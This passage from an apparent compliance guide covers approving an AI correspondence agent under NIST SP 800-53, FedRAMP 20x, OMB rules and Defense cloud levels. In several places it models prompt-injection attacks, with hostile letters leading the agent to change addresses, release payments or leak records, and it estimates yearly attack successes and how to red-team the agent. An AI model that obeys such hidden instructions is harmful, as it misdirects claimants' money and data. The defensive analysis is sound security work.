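Defences tend to look best in their developers' own tests. According to Dziemian and colleagues, adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences for which no successful attacks had been reported. An approver should therefore give little weight to a vendor's perfect score on a fixed set of old attacks, and ask for results from testers who knew the defence and had time to work around it. Neither NIST's tests nor the competition measured payment limits, approval queues or other safeguards outside the model, so the team has to measure those in its own system.

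### A year of attacks on the correspondence agent

If one message in 1,000 carries an attack, the 10,000 daily messages include 10 attacks. If the agent obeys 2% of these, a rate within the competition's range and far below the one half assumed earlier, 73 attacks succeed each year. An approval step that stops 90% of them would leave about 7. These estimates depend heavily on the model's resistance. Without the approval step, 18 attacks would succeed each year at the competition's lowest rate and 310 at its highest.

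The sum leaves out several things, and most of them make matters worse:

- Attackers learn. Someone who sends 25 different attacks, each with an independent 2% chance, has about a 40% chance that at least one works, and can then send copies of the winner.
- Reviewers may not catch 90%. If the agent proposes 200 address changes a day and all the successful attacks are among them, only one request in 1,000 is bad. It is hard to stay alert for that.
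- Some harm bypasses approval. A reply that leaks a record never enters the queue if only payments and address changes do.
- Successes differ in size. Seven payments of $500 cost $3,500, but one success with a credential that opens the whole database could expose every claimant.
- The agent also makes mistakes that no attacker caused.

Approval also takes staff time. At three minutes each, 200 reviews a day take ten hours. The calculation is a poor forecast but a reasonable way to compare designs. One comparison is whether clerks would prevent more harm by spending those ten hours confirming new addresses by phone.

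### The same controls in SP 800-53

SP 800-53 groups its controls into families. The eight safeguards fit into them as follows, with the settings that each environment would typically use.

| Safeguard | SP 800-53 families | At the benefits agency | At the health insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Identification and Authentication; Access Control | Same agent account; its owner and reviewers sign in with government identity cards, which require formal identity proofing | Same agent account; the company sets its own identity checks and sign-in method |
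| Short-lived, narrow permissions | Access Control; Identification and Authentication | No change | No change |
| Approved tools | Configuration Management; Supply Chain Risk Management | Same list and limits; federal rules may exclude a supplier | Same list and limits; the company chooses suppliers |
| Isolation | System and Communications Protection | Same restrictions; encryption must use government-validated modules | Same restrictions; strong current encryption, validated if a contract requires it |
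| Separating instructions from content | System and Information Integrity; Access Control | No change | No change |
| Human approval | Access Control | No change | No change |
| Action logs | Audit and Accountability | Same contents; federal logging and records rules set retention | Same contents; company policy, law and contracts set retention |
| Stop and undo | Incident Response; Contingency Planning | Same drill; federal reporting duties | Same drill; duties to regulators and customers |

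The settings that differ between government and commercial deployments mostly concern people, records and suppliers. An access token that expires after ten minutes is equally sensible in both, and a letter containing malicious instructions affects the agent the same way in either.

Separating instructions from content is the requirement that fits SP 800-53 least well. SP 800-53 has controls for checking inputs and for restricting where information flows, but input checks usually test whether data has the right form, such as whether a date field contains a date. A hostile sentence in a letter would pass because it is valid English. The two-model design fits better because it turns the problem into one of information flow.

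A team can check for gaps by comparing its safeguards with the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses. OWASP released the list on 9 December 2025, according to the security vendor NeuralTrust, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes it as built from real incidents. The risks listed in FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* closely match the safeguards. "Agent Goal Hijack" covers the hostile letter, and "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" covers the reviewer who believes the agent's summary. Controlling tools helps address "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", isolation helps address "Unexpected Code Execution", and labelling saved notes helps address "Memory & Context Poisoning". "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" would matter only if the correspondence agent worked with other agents.

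The list covers risks but not the controls an assessor will look for. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* helps by linking 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's. If the insurer later bids for a federal contract, the crosswalk could save it some work.

### Control overlays, and the missing ones for agents

SP 800-53 has to suit systems as different as payroll databases and weather satellites, so many of its controls leave blanks for each organisation to fill in, such as when a session must end. An overlay is a ready-made adjustment of the controls for one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, control enhancements and supplementary guidance, derived by tailoring a baseline. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select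 controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and fill in the blanks. An overlay for agents might require a session to end when the agent finishes each letter, and explain how to apply input checks to text that a model will read.

No SP 800-53 control overlay for AI agents exists yet. NIST began the project to write them in August 2025 with a concept paper (NIST, 2025). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS, to follow the executive order on "Super Intelligence". The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned overlays, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. In early December 2026, only the overlay for predictive AI, which covers systems such as credit scoring, had any text, and that was an annotated outline from January.

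The correspondence agent would probably come under the single-agent overlay even though it uses two models, because the model that reads the letters has no tools and takes no actions. A team that splits the work among several models with tools should expect the multi-agent overlay to apply.

Until then, the benefits agency has to do the tailoring itself. It can start from the moderate baseline and record the value it chose for each relevant control, any change it made for the agent, and the reason. If it writes these notes as an overlay, it should be fairly easy to replace them with NIST's version later. The insurer could use the same notes as its internal standard. The agency's assessor may disagree with the team's choices, so the team should settle them with the assessor and the authorizing official before testing begins.

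## Getting an agent approved for a US civilian agency

A civilian agency approves an agent in two stages. FedRAMP certifies the cloud service that supplies the model, and the agency then authorizes the whole system that uses it. The vendor does most of the work in the first stage, and the agency does nearly all of it in the second. Defence agencies add their own requirements.

FedRAMP now calls its finding a "certification" instead of an "authorization" so that people don't confuse it with permission to run a system, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A certification means a service has completed a standard assessment whose results any agency can reuse. FedRAMP warns that certification "does not determine how secure a cloud service provider is".

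### The older route: Rev5

Rev5 is named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. The provider describes in writing how it meets each control in a baseline, and an independent assessor tests those descriptions. The 2023 baselines contain 156 controls at the low level, 323 at moderate and 410 at high. Providers typically have to build a separate government version of their product, with its own infrastructure and compliance staff. As a result, a model vendor's government customers can get new models later than its other customers.

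Most Rev5 applicants also need an agency sponsor, which must issue its own ATO and send FedRAMP the signed letter before FedRAMP certifies the service. Finding a sponsor is hard for a new vendor because agencies prefer services that are already certified. FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "a program operating in crisis" at the start of the 2025 fiscal year. Final authorizations were taking more than a year, sometimes nearly two, and only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

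Agencies can ease the problem when they buy. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) does not require vendors to hold FedRAMP certification before they win a cloud contract, Edwards reported in July (*VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*, 2026). VA's *FedRAMP and Cloud Procurement Clarification* (2026) says this keeps buying flexible while maintaining the department's security standards for operation. An agency with a similar policy can sign with a model vendor whose certification is pending, but it shouldn't promise a launch date.

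### The 20x route

FedRAMP 20x replaces most of the written descriptions with Key Security Indicators. Each indicator is a short statement of a security outcome, and the provider uses measurements to show that it achieves the outcome. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators under ten headings, from staff training to recovery planning. Nearly all of them link to SP 800-53 controls, so an agency that works from the SP 800-53 catalogue can still trace them to the controls it uses.

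A provider applies for 20x without a sponsor. FedRAMP designed 20x for commercial services that run on infrastructure it has already certified, and providers of these services can usually offer agencies their ordinary product. Rev5 is a better fit for a company that runs its own data centres.

The indicator "Securing Non-User Authentication" requires suitably secure sign-in methods for accounts that belong to programs instead of people, and continual review of those methods. To see how a rule like this becomes evidence, suppose a model vendor applies for Class C, roughly equivalent to the old moderate level. The measures and scripts below are invented, but the requirements come from FedRAMP (2026) and FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026).

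1. The vendor records how it meets the indicator. Every program gets a certificate that expires after 24 hours, and no program may use a permanent key.
2. The vendor automates at least two checks, the minimum for each indicator at Class C. One script lists all program accounts every hour and counts those with a permanent key. Another tries to connect with an expired certificate and confirms that the service refuses it.
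3. An independent assessor decides whether the measures satisfy the indicator, whether the scripts are accurate and sufficient, and whether the measures work as intended.
4. The vendor adds a summary of each metric for the past 30 days and, where it has the data, for up to a year. If the first script found four permanent keys in October, a reader should be able to see that.
5. The vendor applies with a package that it has checked within the past seven days and an independent assessment from the past three months.

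Under Rev5, the same subject would require several written descriptions, and the assessor would test a sample. The 20x evidence is fresher and harder to embellish. But the vendor chooses the measures and writes the scripts, and a script that checks only one of the vendor's two cloud accounts could keep reporting zero permanent keys even if the other account had some. The assessor therefore has to read the code. Schellman, an assessment firm, says that assessors now review scripts live, and that most providers have automated only part of their evidence. Its assessors then have to describe in detail where the automation stops, which brings back some of the written narrative used under Rev5.

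### Classes A to D

The Consolidated Rules for 2026 replaced FedRAMP's three impact levels with four classes. A class indicates how much information a provider supplies and how much it commits to reporting afterwards, rather than how much risk is involved. Agencies separately rate their own systems as low, moderate or high, but a system rated moderate will usually need a Class C service because the authorizing official needs that much information.

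| Class | Nearest older label | Typical use | Automated checks per indicator under 20x | 20x applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Pilots with little risk | Optional | Open since 3 August 2026 |
| B | Low | Small-scale or light use | At least one, recommended | Open since 31 August 2026 |
| C | Moderate | Services that a whole agency relies on | At least two, mandatory | Open since 31 August 2026 |
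| D | High | Systems whose failure could cripple an agency or cost lives | At least four, mandatory | Not yet open |

Four dates matter to anyone planning a purchase:

- On 4 July 2026, the new rules took effect for new 20x certifications.
- On 1 January 2027, they become mandatory for everyone, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Providers that already hold a certification get a grace period, which ends with their first independent assessment begun after that date.
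- On 11 June 2027, FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications.
- By 31 December 2028, it plans to end existing Rev5 certifications, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

This schedule could leave a gap for Class D. In July, FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot 20x Class D late in the year and offer it formally in early 2027. Until then, a new service can reach Class D only through Rev5 with a sponsor. If the pilot overruns by a few months, new services will have no route to Class D after 11 June. This risk matters to an agency that puts an agent into emergency dispatch, but not to the benefits agency, which rated its system moderate.

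### Which existing assessments count

FedRAMP accepts commercial evidence as a starting point only for Class A. The provider needs a qualifying assessment from the past 12 months.

| Existing assessment | Does it count towards Class A? |
|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Yes |
| GovRAMP, at any level | Yes |
| FedRAMP Rev5 or FedRAMP Ready, at any level | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | No |
| HITRUST or CMMC Level 2 | No |

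A SOC 2 Type II report covers how a company's controls worked over a period of months. A Type I report, which describes them on a single date, does not qualify. According to LexBlog, the January 2026 proposal also included ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security; HITRUST, which is common in health care; and the defence department's CMMC. All three are missing from the final list in the rules that FedRAMP (2026) now applies. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (2026) explains that the programme would add frameworks gradually, starting with SOC 2 because agencies already relied on it most for their own pilots. A vendor with only an ISO certificate may therefore be able to use it later, but has no date to plan around.

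GovRAMP, formerly StateRAMP, is a nonprofit programme that does roughly for state and local governments what FedRAMP does for federal agencies, and it also builds on SP 800-53. Its *Authorized Product List* gives each product's status, impact level and assessor. For example, Atlassian's government cloud has been authorized at the moderate level since January 2026. A vendor that sold an agent to a state first can reuse its GovRAMP work for FedRAMP Class A, but a moderate GovRAMP listing does not convert into Class C.

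Even for Class A, a SOC 2 report is not enough. The provider also has to explain how it handles seven of the Key Security Indicators:

- logging changes
- restricting network traffic
- reviewing staff training
- automating account management
- signing in without passwords
- reviewing incident procedures
- encrypting or otherwise securing information

FedRAMP tells applicants that writing "see SOC 2 report" under these headings "is not particularly helpful". It also offers no way to qualify for Classes B, C or D through outside frameworks. Once a Class A service has a federal customer, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. Agencies should not authorize a Class A service for longer than 12 months unless the provider is actively seeking a higher class.

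The insurer's model vendor probably already has a SOC 2 Type II report. That report could get the vendor's service into a small federal trial within months, but it would not get the correspondence agent into production at the benefits agency.

### What 20x has produced so far

The first pilot, at the low level, drew 26 submissions and had produced 12 authorizations when it closed in September 2025, according to FedRAMP's *Timeline*. The second, at the moderate level, drew 14 submissions and produced eight initial authorizations. FedRAMP expected to approve more from both groups, so these figures don't give a final pass rate.

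On 18 August 2025, FedRAMP published criteria for prioritizing AI services, and it added ChatGPT to the priority list two weeks later, according to its changelog. The second pilot was open only to prioritized AI services, services that had passed the first pilot, and a few types of tool that FedRAMP itself needed.

Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, received the first full Class C certification under the new rules, covering its enterprise product and API platform. Will (2026) reported this on 3 November in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. OpenAI's ChatGPT holds a pilot certification at Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government holds one at Class B. Seven services had full Class A certifications, none had a full Class B, and nearly 100 products were in progress, some of them from Anthropic. FedRAMP's public marketplace now labels pilot certifications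 so buyers can distinguish them from full ones.

### Whether speed weakens scrutiny

FedRAMP used to take up to two years per service and now wants to certify thousands, which raises the worry that it is looking less closely at each one. Several commenters on the Class A proposal doubted the quality of SOC 2 Type II audits. FedRAMP's *RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* had proposed accepting those audits without a further check by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor, and the final rules leave that check optional. FedRAMP (2026) also acknowledged in its review of the second pilot that assessors were unsure how deeply to test services at the higher levels.

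In a November blog post, which Will quotes, FedRAMP conceded that 20x had "at times felt overwhelmingly fast" to people in government, but pointed out that the first Class A certification came more than 17 months after the programme's launch. That answers the complaint that FedRAMP designed the programme hastily, but reveals little about how carefully it reviews each service. FedRAMP also said that it knew about SOC 2's weaknesses and was limiting Class A to low-risk pilots because of them. This is a decent answer as long as agencies respect the limit, but the rules only advise them to, and an agency may use a Class A service for something more sensitive if it adds its own safeguards.

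The better argument for 20x is that annual assessments were never as thorough as they looked. In Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*, FedRAMP's director and chief of staff said the aim is to replace point-in-time assessments with persistent assurance. A script that runs every hour will catch a permanent key that an assessor who visits once a year would miss. Delays also weakened security, because agencies that didn't want to wait ran their own pilot authorizations outside the FedRAMP process, and other agencies couldn't reuse the results.

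20x probably checks the things it measures better than Rev5 did. It also leaves more to the agency, which has to read the evidence and decide whether it is enough, and agencies have an uneven record on cloud security. *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), an audit by GAO, Congress's watchdog, found that four agencies varied in how well they carried out three key cloud security practices. One of the four, VA, runs one of the largest benefits systems in the country. FedRAMP cites a March 2026 report by federal inspectors general on agencies' many failures to meet their responsibilities for cloud services.

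### What certification leaves untested

None of the 46 indicators mentions AI, models or prompts. They cover the computers, accounts and data behind the model, so a vendor could meet all of them with a model that follows every malicious instruction it reads. The closest requirement, in FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), is that providers look for vulnerabilities using suitable techniques such as penetration testing and bug bounties. A vendor may treat prompt injection as a vulnerability and test for it, but no rule requires this.

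FedRAMP certification also covers only the cloud service, not software that a vendor supplies for an agency to install and run on its own systems. The rules give "agents" as an example of such software, in the older sense of small programs installed on a computer, but the same reasoning would exclude an AI vendor's scaffolding if the benefits agency ran it on its own servers.

Under FedRAMP (2026), an agency must not require extra information from a certified service unless the agency's head, or someone the head has authorized, finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. This applies to requiring a model vendor's prompt-injection test results. The rule exists because agencies used to repeat one another's assessments, at great cost to vendors. For an agent that moves money, the need is easy to demonstrate because the certification package isn't required to include anything on prompt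 injection. The team should start the paperwork early. It can still ask clarifying questions about the package and test attacks on its own agent without this permission.

### The agency's own authorization

The agency authorizes its own system, which includes the model service as one component. FedRAMP tells agencies never to issue a standalone authorization to operate (ATO) for a cloud service. Here, an ATO for the model service alone would leave out the address and payment tools.

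The team first confirms that it is buying the certified version of the service. For each product, the marketplace now lists the certified services and the outside services the product relies on, including uncertified ones. The team then reads the certification package, follows the vendor's secure configuration guide and documents the controls the agency must operate itself. For the correspondence agent, that means nearly all of the eight safeguards, because the vendor controls only the model and its hosting.

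An assessor then tests the whole system and writes a report. The authorizing official receives this report with the security plan and a list of unfixed weaknesses, each with an owner and a deadline. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. After approval, the agency sends FedRAMP a copy of the ATO letter.

The assessor's attack tests have to cover what certification does not. Suppose the assessor writes 50 hostile letters for each of three outcomes (a false address change, a false payment and a leaked record) and runs each letter 25 times, for a total of 3,750 runs. Even if every attack fails, the true success rate could be as high as 0.08%, using the rule of thumb that the upper limit with 95% confidence is three divided by the number of runs. At the ten attacks a day assumed earlier, that rate would mean about three successful attacks a year.

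The real uncertainty is larger, because repeating a letter 25 times reveals little about letters that the assessor never thought of. The report should therefore also include the results of tests in which the assessor assumed the model was already hijacked and tried to get past the payment limit, the record-by-record tokens and the approval queue. Those results give the official a better basis for a decision than a success rate does.

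### The rules for high-impact AI

A secure agent can still treat people badly, and a separate set of federal rules deals with that. The White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set them out in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to government services. The memo gave agencies a year to put seven minimum practices in place for such systems:

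- testing before deployment
- a written impact assessment, with a review by someone in the agency who did not build the system
- continued monitoring
- training for the people who operate it
- human oversight suited to the risk
- a way for affected people to appeal or get a remedy
- consultation with users and the public

An agency that can't see inside a vendor's model may test it by sending inputs and observing the outputs. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system, with a written justification. OMB can amend the memo, so the team should check the current text before relying on any summary.

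The correspondence agent is very likely high-impact. It releases benefit payments on its own, and a wrong address can cost a claimant a month's income. Human review does not by itself take a system out of the high-impact category, even if the agency argues that clerks make the real decision for anything in the approval queue. The agency would have a better case if the agent only drafted replies for clerks to edit.

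Pre-deployment testing under the OMB memo should catch problems that the security assessment would miss. An assessor looking for attackers may never notice that the agent misreads letters from people who write poor English, and refuses them payments that it grants to others. Many of the same test letters can serve both purposes if the security team and the chief AI officer's staff plan them together. Often they don't, and the project stalls when the second office asks for evidence that the first never collected.

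### Approving the correspondence agent

In this example, the benefits agency's model vendor already holds a full Class C certification, and the agency has built and configured the eight safeguards. The estimates below are assumptions for a system of this size, based on a rate of $120 an hour for staff and assessors.

| Work | Weeks | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Review the certification package and configure the service | 2 | 80 |
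| Write the security plan and the notes on tailored controls | 4 | 400 |
| Independent assessment, with attack tests | 5 | 600 |
| Fix weaknesses and retest | 3 | 300 |
| Impact assessment and privacy review | Alongside the other work | 250 |
| Authorizing official's review | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 16 | 1,670 |

The total comes to about $200,000. A faster schedule is possible in principle, since VA has a memo titled "ATO in 60 Days". But a team could meet that target only if it had most of the evidence ready on the first day. Retesting is the most likely cause of delay. If the assessor finds that the database token opens more than one record, the developers may have to redesign the tool, in which case three weeks won't be enough.

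After that, the approval queue will cost $125,000 a year, assuming ten hours of review a day, 250 working days a year and $50 an hour. The official's decision may depend on the queue, so the agency should fund it before the launch.

An agency whose vendor isn't certified would need a very different schedule. The first full Class C certification came about nine weeks after applications opened, but that excludes months of preparation, and one early case is weak evidence of how long later ones will take. Planning for six to twelve months seems sensible. Reliable figures for the vendor's costs are hard to find, and in January 2026 FedRAMP asked for comments on a proposal about reporting assessment costs. The agency doesn't pay these costs directly, but the vendor will pass some of them on in its price.

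If the vendor had only Class A, the agency could use the time to test the agent on invented letters, with no connection to live records. The test would show how often the agent misfiles an address, which would help with the impact assessment.

With Class C in place, a cautious official would probably sign an ATO with conditions. For the first three months, the agent drafts replies and clerks send them. It then changes addresses, with a clerk approving each change. Payments come last, after the agency confirms that the stop drill works on the live system. The letter should name the model version that the assessor tested and the person who can switch the agent off. It should also state how many successful attacks or wrongly refused payments would return the agent to drafting.

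## Getting an agent approved for US defence and classified work

Like a civilian agency, a defence office needs a finding on the vendor's cloud service and then an ATO for the whole agent. In addition to FedRAMP, the Defense Department runs its own check of the service, limits who may work on it, and controls how the agent connects to it. Companies that keep defence information on their own computers have separate duties.

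The Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense the Department of War. Recent memos use the new name or "DoW", but the laws discussed below still use the old name.

### Cloud impact levels

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) vets cloud services for the department. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts these services into four impact levels (2, 4, 5 and 6), mainly by the information they may hold.

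| Level | Information | FedRAMP baseline | Hosting and separation | Vendor staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information, and some non-public information that isn't CUI | Moderate | Any type of cloud, reached over the internet | No nationality limit |
| 4 | CUI and comparable mission data | Moderate or high, plus defence controls | May share hardware with other customers if software keeps them firmly apart | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons", such as permanent residents |
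| 5 | CUI that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems, such as some military command systems | High, plus defence controls | Federal customers only, on hardware separate from everyone else's | Same as level 4 |
| 6 | Information classified up to SECRET | High, plus defence controls and controls for classified systems | Closed, dedicated system in a facility approved for classified work | US citizens with a security clearance |

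At every level, sensitive data must stay under US legal jurisdiction. The guide dates from January 2025 and refers to FedRAMP's older baselines, so a vendor that holds only a 20x certification should ask DISA how much of the certification it will accept.

The impact level gives little information about what an agent can do. But Level 4 is meant for systems where a loss of integrity would cause no more than serious harm, so if an agent's errors could be catastrophic, the office has to add protections to the contract or use a more secure facility.

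The network connection also changes from level 4 upwards. Defence offices on NIPRNet, the department's main unclassified network, reach level 4 and 5 services through a gateway that the department controls, and an agent's calls to its model have to take the same path. DISA also expects the service to keep working if the department cuts its internet access during a conflict. An agent whose scaffolding checks postal addresses against a public website, for example, could pass every test and then stop working when that access is cut.

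### Provisional authorization and the ATO

DISA approves a cloud service by granting it a provisional authorization. As with FedRAMP certification, the office using the service still needs an ATO from its own authorizing official. The provisional authorization covers only that service, not everything the vendor sells. A vendor's model service that runs on another company's authorized cloud inherits some of that cloud's protections but needs its own provisional authorization.

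Google holds provisional authorizations at levels 2, 4 and 5 for its cloud. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, they apply only if customers use its Assured Workloads product and a higher support plan, neither of which comes with an ordinary Google Cloud account.

Defence contracting rules generally require the provisional authorization before the department awards a contract, so VA's practice of signing first and waiting for certification usually won't work here. But the department's chief information officer can waive the requirement, and a vendor that will run a private copy in a government facility can get the authorization later.

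A new vendor needs a cleared facility to get a level 6 authorization, and it needs a classified contract to get the facility cleared. DISA acknowledges that the vendor therefore cannot get the authorization before it wins a contract. This gives an advantage to companies that already do classified work.

### The 2025 change in risk management

Authorizing officials used to follow the Risk Management Framework, a series of steps leading to an authority to operate (ATO), which was often valid for three years. In September 2025, the Department of War announced a replacement, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which has five phases: design, build, test, onboarding and operations. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* says the new process emphasises automation and continuous monitoring, and that officials had vowed for months to "blow up" the old framework.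 AFCEA, a defence technology association, reports that the defence act for fiscal year 2026 also orders an expedited review process for products that need an ATO.

Continuous monitoring should suit agents better than a review every three years, because a vendor can replace a model overnight. But ordinary security dashboards track measures such as unpatched computers and failed logins, and a hijacked agent that releases payments with a valid credential would affect neither. The team has to add other measures, such as how the agent handles hostile letters in nightly tests and the share of address changes that clerks reject.

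Some of the department's 2026 guidance deals with AI directly. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. The guidance matters more to a team that uses a coding agent to write the correspondence agent's tools than to the official who decides whether the finished agent may answer letters.

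The department has already approved several commercial AI products for its staff. On 31 August 2026 it announced that ChatGPT and Grok were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing and covers only unclassified work, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

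### Contractors' own systems: SP 800-171 and CMMC

A contractor that holds CUI on its own systems has to meet the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, Revision 2. NIST has published a third revision, but the department still enforces the second. None of the requirements mentions AI agents, but several apply to them. One limits access to authorized users and processes acting on their behalf. Another requires the company to trace actions to individual users, so an agent can't share an engineer's login.

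The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks whether contractors meet these requirements. Level 1 covers basic protections for contract information that isn't CUI. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements, and Level 3 adds more for especially sensitive programmes. Phase I, which began in November 2025, relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase II, which was due to begin on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors that handle CUI to pass an independent assessment before they could win a contract (Holland & Knight, 2026).

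Phase I remains in force because the Department of War suspended Phase II on 13 July. Under a companion memo, contracting officers must remove third-party Level 2 and government-assessed Level 3 requirements from solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The suspension did not reduce the security requirements themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Department of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) confirms that contractors must still complete self-assessments and follow DFARS 252.204-7012, the contract clause on protecting defence information.

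To assess itself at Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for most requirements it fails to meet. If it scores at least 88, it can get a conditional status while it fixes certain gaps. A senior company official then affirms the result, and the government can bring a fraud claim if the official knowingly makes a false statement. The department also carries out some assessments itself.

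The argument for the pause is that audits are expensive, especially for small companies. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the pause. The respondents included contractors who would have had to pay for the audits, so their support is unsurprising, and it doesn't show that self-assessments are accurate. A company may believe it blocks unapproved AI services when it has only told its staff not to use them.

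Many contractors are preparing for independent assessment anyway. Most respondents to a Redspin survey were still pursuing Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may be more interested in certification than most contractors. In October, the task force reviewing the programme outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). A contractor that plans to use an agent on CUI would be wise to keep evidence that an outsider could check, in case the audits return.

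### When an employee gives CUI to a commercial agent

Suppose a company makes brake parts for army trucks. An engineer there uploads a drawing marked CUI to a commercial agent through her personal subscription and asks it for maintenance instructions.

1. The service stores the drawing and passes its contents to the model. The agent may save a note in its memory or search the web for a part number, which sends some of the information to another company.
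2. A data spill has now occurred. DISA uses the standard government definition, under which a spill is an incident that puts classified information or CUI on a system not authorized to hold it. It makes no difference whether anyone at the vendor opens the drawing.
3. The company records what she uploaded and which tools the agent used. It should do this before she deletes the conversation, which may be the only record.
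4. The company reports the spill. The defence contract clause gives it 72 hours from discovery to report a cyber incident, and an upload like this probably counts as one.
5. The company asks the vendor to delete every copy, including backups. The most reliable method is to destroy the encryption key, but that requires the customer to control the key, which a personal subscription is unlikely to allow. If the vendor has already trained a model on the drawing, deleting the file won't remove what the model learned.

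The company also has to check whether its self-assessment was correct. If ten other engineers have been doing the same thing, it probably wasn't.

The contract clause lets contractors put CUI in an outside cloud service only if the service meets security requirements equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline. Blocking other AI services on company computers helps, but engineers can still use them on their phones, so the company should give them an approved agent that can do the work they need. Engineers also need to recognise CUI. Contractors told the department that its offices mark CUI inconsistently, and an engineer who receives an unmarked drawing may not know that a rule applies.

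### What Congress has ordered on AI security

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires security rules for the Defense Department's AI and that of its contractors.

Section 1512 required the department to set a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must address prompt injection by name, along with threats such as model tampering, data leakage and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The department also owed Congress a report by 31 August on its existing practices, including staff use of unauthorized AI software. Since both dates have passed, a team should ask its authorizing official what the department now requires under this section before writing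 a security plan.

Section 1513 requires a security framework for companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI that the department acquires. The department must then impose the framework through its contracting rules. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the framework should extend existing programmes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The department must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Congress set a 180-day deadline for a status update but none for the framework.

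In *CMMC for AI*, the lawyer Ferraro treats section 1513 as an AI counterpart to CMMC. The comparison is now awkward, because the department suspended CMMC's independent assessments seven months after the act passed. The department could still build the AI framework on self-assessment, but that would be weak protection for a frontier model against a foreign intelligence service, which seems to be one of the threats the section is meant to address.

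Section 1533 requires a separate framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027. The framework must include testing procedures and security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). An article in Lawfare suggests that the department may implement it with less attention to safety than the text implies, but finds the Pentagon and Congress broadly aligned on AI cybersecurity.

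Congress was still working on the next act in early December 2026. A subcommittee text from the House Armed Services Committee proposes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Reporting would help approvers, who currently learn little about failures in other offices, but rapid deployment could leave them less time to use that information.

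### Isolated and classified networks

A level 6 cloud is closed to the internet, but offices can reach it over SIPRNet, the department's SECRET network. Some sites are more isolated and have no permanent link to any other network. DISA's guide does not cover information above SECRET or some local systems, so those deployments follow other defence rules.

An agent on a closed network can't call a vendor's public API, so its model has to run inside the network, either as a service in the classified cloud or on the site's own hardware. Large models need a lot of specialised chips, so a small site may have to use a weaker model than the one the agent's developers tested. In that case, the assessor should repeat the attack tests on the model the site will run.

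Updates arrive late because staff have to bring each one across the boundary, scan it and test it. If the vendor fixes a weakness in March and the site installs the fix in June, attackers have three months to study the public version and work out what changed. The site needs a way to restrict the affected tool in the meantime.

The logs stay inside the network as well, so the vendor can't check them for misuse. The site needs its own staff to do that, and enough storage for complete records. Support is also slower, because at level 6 vendor staff with access must be US citizens with clearances, and the site can't email a failing prompt to the vendor if it contains classified text. Someone has to reproduce the fault with invented data first.

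The agent also loses tools such as web search and outside email. This makes it less useful but easier to secure, because an attacker has fewer ways to get data out. Hostile instructions can still get in through a document an analyst copies from the internet. Clearance doesn't entitle a user to every file, and if the agent's credential opens files the user has no need to see, a simple request for a summary could expose them.

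### The correspondence agent at a military benefits office

A military benefits office could keep most of the civilian agency's design. The letters contain personal and medical details, some of them CUI, so the office would probably need level 4, or level 5 if its authorizing official wants more protection. In addition to its Class C certification, the model vendor would need a provisional authorization at the right level, normally before the office signs the contract.

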